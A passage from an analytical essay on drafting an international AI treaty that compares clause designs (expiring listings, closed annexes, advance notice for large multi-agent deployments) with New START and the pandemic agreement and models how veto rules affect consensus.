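The MIRI draft's thirty-day rule works on this principle. State B would have to stop its agents for ninety days even if they turned out to be harmless, so the clause can cover too much at first. Later it can cover too little, because listings expire. If the conference meets once a year and listings come at random times, only about a quarter of them would still be in force when it next met. States that fear an accident would favour the clause, and leading AI states might tolerate it because each listing expires automatically. But the ban on renewal would lead to a new dispute, since State B could replace some of its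 agents and the parties would have to decide whether the evidence was still the same.

Governments that fear quiet expansion may prefer to exclude the usual evidence for it.

> In interpreting this Agreement, no one may rely on the parties' conduct in applying it or on any document of the secretariat.

Under this clause, State A could not use the 85 governments' reporting forms to show that "system" includes groups. State B could report its agents every year without weakening its case, so it might report them more fully. A court could still decide from the treaty's text and purpose alone that a group is a system, and it might rely more on the purpose because it would have less evidence of what governments thought. The clause makes it more likely that a dangerous system stays outside the treaty, but it also prevents parties from narrowing the treaty's scope by leaving their own agents off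 the forms. Small countries that cannot check every form would have reason to support the clause. All the parties together could still agree later to disregard it.

The pandemic agreement has a more modest version in Article 22, which denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to change national laws or impose measures such as lockdowns and vaccination mandates. The article does not prevent anyone from citing the secretariat's documents as evidence of what the agreement means. Such a clause may be worth including mainly for reassurance. HHS claimed that the amended health regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns, although the WHO's recommendations under those regulations are not binding.

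A closed list gives the most certainty.

> This Agreement applies only to the kinds of system in Annex 1. The parties may add a kind of system by amending the annex.

Like the closed list discussed earlier, this one would leave out the test system, and any other new danger, until the parties added it. A list may also keep a kind of system long after better defences have made it harmless. Companies would favour a list because their lawyers could tell them whether a project was legal before they invested. Parliaments would also favour one if each addition required their consent.

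New START named each side's existing missiles and bombers, but it also covered any "new type" that met its definitions, as the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains. Only "new kinds" of weapon, which did not meet those definitions, had to go to the joint commission for discussion. An AI treaty could likewise list known systems and add a general definition for their successors. It would then cover the test system only if that system met the definition, so the parties would again dispute what "system" and "training" mean.

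A duty to consult warns other states before a system starts running. New START let a party deploy a disputed weapon during the talks. An AI treaty would instead need to delay a disputed system while states consult, and the duty to consult would need a trigger that does not depend on the treaty terms in dispute.

> A party shall notify the others at least sixty days before anyone under its jurisdiction first runs more than 1,000 cooperating agents, and shall consult any party that asks. No one may run them during that period.

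State B could not avoid this clause by arguing that its agents were not a "system", because the trigger is the number of agents. State A would learn of the project early enough to ask for tests. But many ordinary businesses might want to run more than 1,000 agents, so the clause would delay a lot of harmless work. After the sixty days, State B could start its agents even if the talks had failed, unless another clause let someone stop it. Countries without advanced AI would gain the most from the notices. Leading developers would resist giving rivals two months' warning of their plans.

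### Vetoes in numbers

The effect of several of these clauses depends on how many governments must agree. Suppose each government with a veto has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposed extension and decides independently. With two veto holders, the extension passes with probability 0.95², or about 90 per cent. With sixty, the probability is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. If each government instead has a 25 per cent chance of objecting, even two veto holders block about 44 per cent of extensions.

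| Who must agree | Each objects 5% of the time | Each objects 25% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both of two veto holders | 90% | 56% |
| All of sixty veto holders | 5% | almost 0% |
| Three-quarters of 120 parties | almost 100% | 55% |

For sixty veto holders to approve extensions 90 per cent of the time, each would have to object less than once in 500 votes. Consensus is therefore very unlikely in a large treaty, even if nearly every government is cooperative. Under a three-quarters rule, a few objections have little effect, but the chance of approval falls quickly as the share of objectors approaches a quarter.

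Real governments do not decide independently. The D.C. Circuit describes the methyl bromide decisions as a consensus among 189 nations. If each nation had independently objected 5 per cent of the time, the chance of consensus would have been about 1 in 16,000, but the parties reached it four months after their deadlock and agreed on further exemptions the next year. Between meetings, governments can trade concessions and change a proposal until the objectors accept it. A government that would readily object alongside nine others may also give way when it is the only one still objecting.

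Allies also often vote together. Under the pandemic agreement, a regional body such as the EU can cast as many votes as it has member states in the agreement. If sixty veto holders voted as three solid blocs, each with a 5 per cent chance of objecting, an extension would pass about 86 per cent of the time. But a proposal may pass only because its sponsors weakened it in bargaining. Any of the sixty governments can demand a concession, so counting the extensions that pass would overstate how much the treaty had grown.

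The assumption of a 5 per cent chance is least realistic for State B, which runs the disputed system. If State B holds a veto, it will almost certainly use it, however many other states hold one. If each of 120 parties were equally likely to run the system, the operator would have a 2 in 120 chance of holding a veto when two states have one, and a 60 in 120 chance when sixty do. But if only two states held vetoes, they would probably be the United States and China, which are also the countries most likely to run such a system.
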